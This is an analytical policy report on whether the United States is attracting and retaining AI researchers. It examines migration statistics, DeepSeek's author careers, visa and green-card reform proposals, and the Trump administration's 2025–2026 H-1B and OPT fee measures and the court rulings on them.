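The NeurIPS studies count people by where they work now, and many of those in the United States arrived long ago. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, tracks movement instead, and reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone.

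The two percentages imply that for every 100 people who moved in 2017, 55 moved in the year before the latest one and 11 in the latest. The number fell by 45 over several years, then by 44 in one year. A drop that sudden needs a second year of data before anyone treats it as permanent.

Stanford HAI describes the count as the number of scholars moving to the United States, which suggests it includes only arrivals. If it also subtracts people who left, some of the fall could come from more departures, and the count would be evidence about retention as well as attraction. Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers still enter the United States than leave it.

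University enrolment has fallen much less. *Washington Update*, from FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, reports that the number of international science and engineering students fell 9% between 2024 and 2025, mainly because the number of master's students from India fell 24%. Few master's students write NeurIPS papers, so this fall would barely show in the conference data. At the top of the field, Ma and Yang also found a smaller share of Indian researchers working in the United States than in 2022.

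### Reading the Carnegie figures

Ma and Yang report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and that China had a net loss of 1,729. These figures seem to count moves over whole careers, some of them decades old, rather than one year's migration. In a sample of about 10,300 researchers, 34% (about 3,500) work in the United States and 13% (about 1,340) took their first degree there. The difference is about 2,160, almost exactly the reported gain. The gain shows that America still has far more researchers than it educated as undergraduates, but it does not contradict Stanford's finding that arrivals have collapsed.

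The American "retention rate" of 89% is similarly easy to misread. Ma and Yang compare it with China's 69%, which is the share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China. By the same definition, the 89% is the share of researchers with American first degrees who work in the United States. Stan also reads it that way, describing the talent that each place kept as "its own". The figure almost certainly leaves out immigrants who took their first degree abroad, so it cannot be used to update CSET's stay rates, even though it is close to them.

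The most quoted number is the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to US-origin researchers in China, which is 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Origin means the country of a researcher's first degree. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) describes each US-origin researcher in China as one who "made the reverse move from the United States to China", which a reader could easily take to include Yang Zhilin. The ratio doesn't count him as US-origin because his first degree is Chinese. Among the 100 people that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, about one returned to China for every nine who stayed in America. The ratio does count Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States and then went home, so a rise in such returns could explain part of the fall from 46 to 30.

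In Ma and Yang's sample, fewer than one in twenty researchers working in China took their first degree elsewhere, compared with about two-thirds of those working in the United States. This supports the claim that China cannot easily attract outsiders. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes how China now offers foreign scientists large research grants as well as a visa. Zwetsloot was right that foreigners would not move to China in large numbers, but China still overtook the United States in this sample by educating more researchers and keeping more of them at home.

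American employers also depend on Chinese graduates more than before. In 2022, 38% of the leading researchers at US organisations had Chinese first degrees, according to KrASIA, and Ma and Yang found that this share had since risen by 4 points. But it is a larger share of a smaller total, and Chinese-origin researchers in the United States fell from about 16% of all NeurIPS authors in 2022 to about 14% in 2025. Ma has nevertheless presented the 4-point rise as a sign that America still attracts Chinese talent.

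### What conference papers miss

Leading American companies keep much of their most valuable research secret, and a NeurIPS sample misses researchers who publish nothing. Google had more authors than any other institution in 2022 but no longer did by 2025. Some of that change may be because Google published less, in which case the American share of 34% is too low. Chinese companies that describe their models in public papers are undercounted less.

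Staff lists offer a partial check, and the Chinese news site Phoenix cites two in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The Economist found that 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Chinese talent matters at both companies, but the two figures are too far apart to support an industry-wide estimate.

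Broader counts even disagree about which country has more AI researchers. Phoenix quotes the data company Digital Science as counting 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI says that the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country "by far". Both can be right, because Stanford's count includes developers, many of whom never publish. For the argument about retention, whether each count is rising or falling is more useful than which country leads.

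### DeepSeek and American training

If China can train leading researchers itself, keeping those who come to America will slow China down less. DeepSeek is the obvious test, because its R1 model briefly matched the best American model in February 2025. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update, published through Stanford's Hoover Institution, covers seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions, slightly less than the 55.2% of a year earlier.

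Zegart and Johnston also report that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and conclude that American institutions "train researchers who leave". Their sample cannot support that conclusion, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and its authors are likely to be in China. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese students train in America, 900 stay, 100 go home and 20 of those join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek would find that all 20 returned, although the true return rate was 10%. Measuring that rate requires starting with people in America and following them forward, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

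The career records come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers that has trouble telling apart people with the same name. In *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, Zhao and Chen (2025) checked its author records against papers they had matched to individual scholars and found that many records contained other people's work. Under one common Chinese name, they found three unrelated sets of institutions, probably belonging to three people. In *Significant errors in author information* (Augustyn, 2026), a user also reported that an author's record had apparently been mixed up with a biomedical researcher's.

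Some DeepSeek authors' records may have been merged with other people's. The first study lists a children's hospital, a cancer centre and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen among the DeepSeek authors' American affiliations. Some AI engineers do come from medical research, but merged records are a likelier explanation for at least some of these. Such errors would make people who never left China look as if they had worked abroad, which would exaggerate how much DeepSeek benefited from American training. The true share of authors with purely Chinese careers could therefore be higher than 53.5%. It could also be lower, because the catalogue would not show a year that a student spent abroad without publishing.

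Even allowing for these errors, the study shows that a Chinese company can build a leading model with a team that mostly trained and worked at home. It is weaker evidence that American experience no longer helps. In the first study, the 49 authors with some American affiliation had a median of 565 citations, against 249 for all authors. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers, a smaller proportion than in the team as a whole. Records that merge people with the same name could inflate both differences, because they add a namesake's citations and foreign addresses. However, 31 of the 49 authors with an American affiliation had spent just one year in the United States, which may have been too little to shape their later work.

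Researchers trained in China can still move to America later in their careers. According to Phoenix, He Kaiming studied at Tsinghua, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and then joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. There he and his colleagues developed ResNet, a way of training very deep neural networks. Their paper on it is the most cited research paper of this century, according to *Nature*. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. As more Chinese students take their doctorates at home, America will have to recruit more of them as established researchers, as it did him. That is harder than keeping a graduate who already lives in the country, because an established researcher in Beijing has a job, colleagues and often a family there.

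## What reformers propose and what Washington has done

Most reform proposals start with the places where graduates get stuck between a student visa and a green card. Only Congress can raise the caps on H-1B visas and green cards. The president and the agencies control much of the rest, including who qualifies for an uncapped visa and how long the paperwork takes. They can act faster than Congress, but the next president can undo their changes.

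CSET and CNAS in 2019, and Zwetsloot in 2021, called for both legislation and executive action. NSCAI prioritized a new law, the National Security Immigration Act, and also recommended smaller changes for agencies to make. By March 2025, Congress had passed no such legislation. That month, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours more skilled immigration, published *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025). Nearly all of its 11 recommendations were for the executive branch.

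### Work after the degree

In the last purely random H-1B lottery, held in 2025, employers entered about 344,000 registrations for 85,000 visas. The government selected about 120,000, more than the number of visas, because some employers never complete the application. A candidate's chance of selection was about 35%. At those odds, someone who entered three years in a row would have a 27% chance of losing every time. Candidates with a master's degree or doctorate from a US university have better odds because they get a second draw.

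CNAS wanted Congress to raise the cap and exempt people with advanced degrees, which would take most foreign AI graduates out of the lottery. NSCAI preferred a separate visa for "emerging and disruptive" technologies. The National Science Foundation would list the critical fields every three years, and students, researchers and founders in those fields could apply regardless of existing caps. The two proposals would have much the same effect for AI, since AI would be on any such list.

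Congress could also write OPT into statute. That would admit nobody new, but it would stop an administration from ending the programme by regulation.

The O-1, the uncapped visa for extraordinary ability, is the easiest route to widen without Congress. At the time of NSCAI's report, the government issued only 15,000 to 18,000 new ones a year. The commission asked the immigration service to require fewer than three of the eight criteria and to count achievements in industry, because some leading engineers have never published a major paper. It also wanted the criteria clearly defined. If an article in one of a field's top five journals counted as publication in a "major outlet", many new PhDs would meet that criterion. The Institute for Progress proposes letting the spouses of O-1 holders work and letting researchers renew their visas inside the United States, as most did until 2004. Researchers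 who attend a conference abroad can now wait months for a consulate to renew their visas before they can return.

### Permanent residence

NSCAI proposed giving a green card, exempt from the overall and country caps, to every foreign graduate with a STEM doctorate from an accredited American university who had a STEM job offer and posed no security risk. Zwetsloot's projections for 2025 imply about 17,000 foreign STEM doctorates a year, so even if all of them stayed, the scheme would be small compared with the existing quota of 140,000. A new AI PhD from India would have to pass a background check but would no longer wait decades for a green card.

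The scheme would leave out master's graduates, who outnumber new PhDs in AI-related fields by about fifteen to one. It would also accept a doctorate from any accredited university, which could tempt weaker universities to sell places to people who mainly want a green card. Requiring a job offer gives some protection against that.

NSCAI's other large proposal was to double the statutory quota from 140,000 to 280,000 green cards a year. It reasoned that the H-1B could go back to covering temporary jobs if employers could sponsor green cards more easily. But even if all the extra cards went to people already waiting, clearing a backlog of 1.2 million would take nearly nine years. The blueprint also kept the country cap for everyone except the new PhDs, so Indian engineers already in the queue would still wait much longer than others.

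A quicker measure is to "recapture" unused green cards. Agencies try not to exceed the annual cap and often issue fewer than it allows, and by 2009 more than 326,000 had gone unused. Recapturing them would add the equivalent of over two years of the employment quota, but only once. NSCAI was unsure whether the agencies had the legal power to recapture green cards and advised them to go to Congress if they did not. The Institute for Progress treats recapture as something the administration can do itself.

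CNAS and the Institute for Progress also wanted to add AI occupations to Schedule A, the Labor Department's list of jobs with too few American workers. An employer filling a listed job can skip the slow process of proving that no qualified American is available. The list covers nurses and physical therapists but no STEM occupation, and the department has not updated it since the 1990s. Adding AI occupations would eliminate a large part of the wait for European applicants but only a small part for Indian applicants, because it would not create any new green cards.

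### Founders

Of the 50 "most promising" American AI start-ups on a 2019 Forbes list, 66% had an immigrant founder, according to CSET research cited by the Institute for Progress. An estimated 72% of those immigrant founders had first come on student visas. The list shows that founders often come from the same group of international students as researchers, though it cannot show how many other companies never started because of visa rules.

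NSCAI asked Congress for an entrepreneur visa that would give founders a trial period to build a company. Officials would judge founders by the capital they had raised and the jobs they could create for Americans. Until Congress acts, the president can use the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets the immigration service grant founders a temporary stay. NSCAI wanted the government to advertise the rule, and the Institute for Progress wants faster processing for a fee. The rule relies on the government's power to admit people case by case, so founders who use it get no direct path to a green card.

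### Screening and recruiting

Reformers propose to address the fear of technology transfer by vetting individuals. NSCAI wanted the FBI and the intelligence agencies to vet each PhD graduate before they received a green card. The Institute for Progress would go further and have the Pentagon recruit abroad, perhaps from Chinese AI laboratories, in a programme modelled on the one that brought German rocket scientists to America after 1945. The Pentagon already has 100 H-1B visas a year for researchers on certain defence projects, and uses about 30% of them.

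Recruiting from Chinese laboratories would conflict with existing policy. In May 2020 President Trump's Proclamation 10043 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support Beijing's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which directs civilian research to military use. Trump argued that China uses some of its students to collect intellectual property. President Biden kept the proclamation in force. Like the visa ban that the House Select Committee proposed in 2025, the proclamation can exclude well-trained people because of where they studied.

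### What Congress and Biden tried

Congress has come close more than once to exempting STEM graduates from the green-card caps. A bill that the Senate passed in 2013 would have exempted people with master's degrees and doctorates from US universities, but the House never voted on it. In February 2022 the House passed the America COMPETES Act, which exempted people with STEM doctorates and some master's degrees, but the Senate's version had no such exemption. Chuck Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, opposed adding immigration changes. The final law, the CHIPS and Science Act, passed that year with tens of billions of dollars for chip factories and no immigration changes.

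Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI worked within the existing caps. It told agencies to speed up visas for AI specialists, clarify the rules for people of extraordinary ability and ask the public about updating Schedule A. Some changes followed, but Schedule A still had no STEM jobs in March 2025. Trump had revoked the order on his first day back in office, arguing that its requirements burdened AI companies, though he did not single out its immigration clauses.

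### Trump's second term

Some of the administration's measures since September 2025 make it harder for people to come from abroad, while others raise the cost of staying for those who have finished a degree in the United States.

| Measure | Bears mainly on | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee, September 2025 | Attraction | Blocked by a court; appeals pending |
| H-1B selection weighted by pay | Both | In use since the 2026 selection |
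| Four-year limit on student stays, July 2026 | Both | Struck down before it took effect |
| $103,265 H-1B fee, August 2026 | Both | Proposed |
| OPT fee of up to $100,000, October 2026 | Retention | Proposed |

Trump justified the first fee in the Federal Register's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) by saying that employers had "deliberately exploited" the H-1B programme to replace Americans with lower-paid, less skilled workers. The fee had previously been between $2,000 and $5,000. Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) reports that the order did not apply to people already in the country on student visas. Google could therefore hire a Chinese student at Stanford without paying the charge, but would have to pay it to bring the same person from Beijing.

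On 8 June 2026 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the $100,000 H-1B visa fee was a tax that Congress had never authorised. In July an appeals court refused to restore the fee while the case continued (Raymond 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). A judge in California also threw out the agencies' policies for collecting it because the agencies had not followed the required rulemaking procedures (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*). In September Trump nevertheless extended the order imposing the fee for another year.

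By then the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had proposed a replacement in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (DHS, 2026). It presents the $103,265 charge as a way to recover the costs of running the immigration system, which may be easier to defend in court than a tax. The charge would apply to every petition under the cap, including those for graduates of American universities, but not to petitions from universities themselves, which are exempt from the cap. For AI companies, the replacement would be a much bigger obstacle to retention than the original.

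The change to H-1B selection may help AI laboratories. According to Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026), selection for fiscal year 2027 was the first to consider wages. Each candidate gets one to four entries, depending on how their salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. This partly answers the complaint that an executive earning $500,000 and a junior analyst had the same chance. A leading laboratory can pay enough to get four entries, but a start-up that pays partly in shares may not be able to.

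The proposed OPT fee is central to the argument about retention. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would charge a university $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for each later one, so three years of work after a STEM degree would cost the university $100,000. The department says it wants to fight fraud and protect American workers. In *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), a spokesperson calls OPT a "pipeline for cheap foreign labor".

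DHS found more than 10,000 OPT participants working for suspicious employers, such as firms that listed a private home as the workplace of hundreds of students. The Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) replies that this is 3% of participants and that DHS could bar those employers instead of charging the fee. DHS also argues that OPT matters little to students because only about 20% used it in 2024, but that figure includes students who are years from graduating. Among graduates, 64% in STEM subjects and 67% of PhDs use it. The institute is right on both points, but DHS's second aim, protecting American workers, does not depend on how common fraud is. DHS expects universities to recommend only their most promising students, which suggests it wants a smaller programme even if every employer is honest.

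The four-year limit on student stays had a similar purpose. DHS wanted a fixed date at which officials could check for fraud and security risks before allowing more time, according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026). Students can now stay for as long as they remain enrolled. Under the limit, nearly every foreign PhD student would have had to apply for an extension, because most doctorates take longer than four years. Judge F. Dennis Saylor struck the rule down on 16 November. He found that DHS had not explained how a discretionary review after four years would catch more fraud, or why the benefit outweighed the cost (Connolly and Rose, *Judge Rules Against Department of Homeland Security Four-Year Visa Cap*, 2026). The government can still appeal.

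For now, a foreign AI student who graduates in the United States faces neither a six-figure fee nor a four-year limit, but she cannot know whether that will still be true when her OPT ends. In 2025, the government also suddenly ended the legal status of thousands of students (Ma and Hollingsworth, 2026, *Trump administration proposes a $70,000 fee for international students*).

### Whether policy moves researchers

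Longer visa backlogs push foreign STEM graduates towards academic posts because universities can hire outside the H-1B cap, according to research cited by the Institute for Progress. These graduates count as retained, although they might have contributed more to the country's AI industry at a company.

It is less clear whether visa rules make AI researchers leave. The institute reports that the share of foreign students who apply for another status after their degree peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by more than 30%. CSET found no such decline among AI PhDs in the years up to 2019. The most likely reason is that employers compete for AI PhDs and will pay lawyers to find them another visa, while a master's graduate in a less sought-after field has to leave when OPT runs out.

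The largest measured response to Trump's H-1B policy came from large IT outsourcing firms, which do little AI research. Their registrations reportedly fell by 92% (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year*, 2026). Infosys entered only 759 people for fiscal year 2027, and Tata Consultancy Services entered 284 (EconoTimes, *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant*, 2026). The White House cited the decline as a reason to extend the fee (Kulkarni, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year*, 2026). The fee and the new selection method were introduced in the same season, so the figures cannot show which of them caused the decline. The government still filled the cap, so other employers took the places the outsourcing firms gave up. Some of those employers were probably AI companies, and if so, the policy improved their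 chances of keeping a graduate.

Some companies move jobs abroad instead of bringing workers to the United States. Reuters reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, is among the large H-1B users now expanding in India. A researcher who joins Google there still works for an American company, but the United States loses her as a colleague, teacher and possible founder.

The 2020 proclamation affected Chinese students more directly. CSET estimated in 2021 that the order could keep 3,000 to 5,000 of them a year from starting graduate STEM programs in the United States, about a fifth of the total. The State Department refused almost 2,000 visas under it in fiscal year 2021. Refusals understate the effect, because students who expect to be refused may not apply. Not all of these students would have worked in AI, but their number is large compared with the 3,000 or so foreign students who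 earn AI-related doctorates in America each year.

Forecasts of the OPT fee's effects vary widely. In a survey by the Institute for Progress, foreign STEM students said they would be 40 to 82% less likely to try to stay under fees of this kind. But students have an incentive to sound alarmed about such a fee, and the survey did not look at AI students separately. The institute also estimated that OPT participation would fall by 23 to 99%, based on an economics paper on how students and employers respond to costs. If that range is even roughly right, DHS is wrong to assume that participation and enrolment would not change. But the range is weak evidence about AI PhDs in particular. A leading AI company could easily afford $100,000 for a researcher it wanted, but the university would get the bill and have to decide whom to sponsor.

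### What China offers

While Washington has been proposing fees, China's Qiming programme, a successor to Thousand Talents, has offered scientists in fields such as chips signing bonuses of several hundred thousand dollars and help with buying a home. In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreigners with science and technology degrees. Unlike the H-1B, it requires no sponsoring employer and has no lottery. But it officially covers exchanges, entrepreneurship and business, with no mention of ordinary jobs, and it does not lead automatically to permanent residence.

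These offers are more likely to sway Chinese scientists abroad than scientists from other countries, because politics and language still deter foreigners. A Chinese engineer in California who loses the H-1B lottery three times can take a job in Beijing without a visa.
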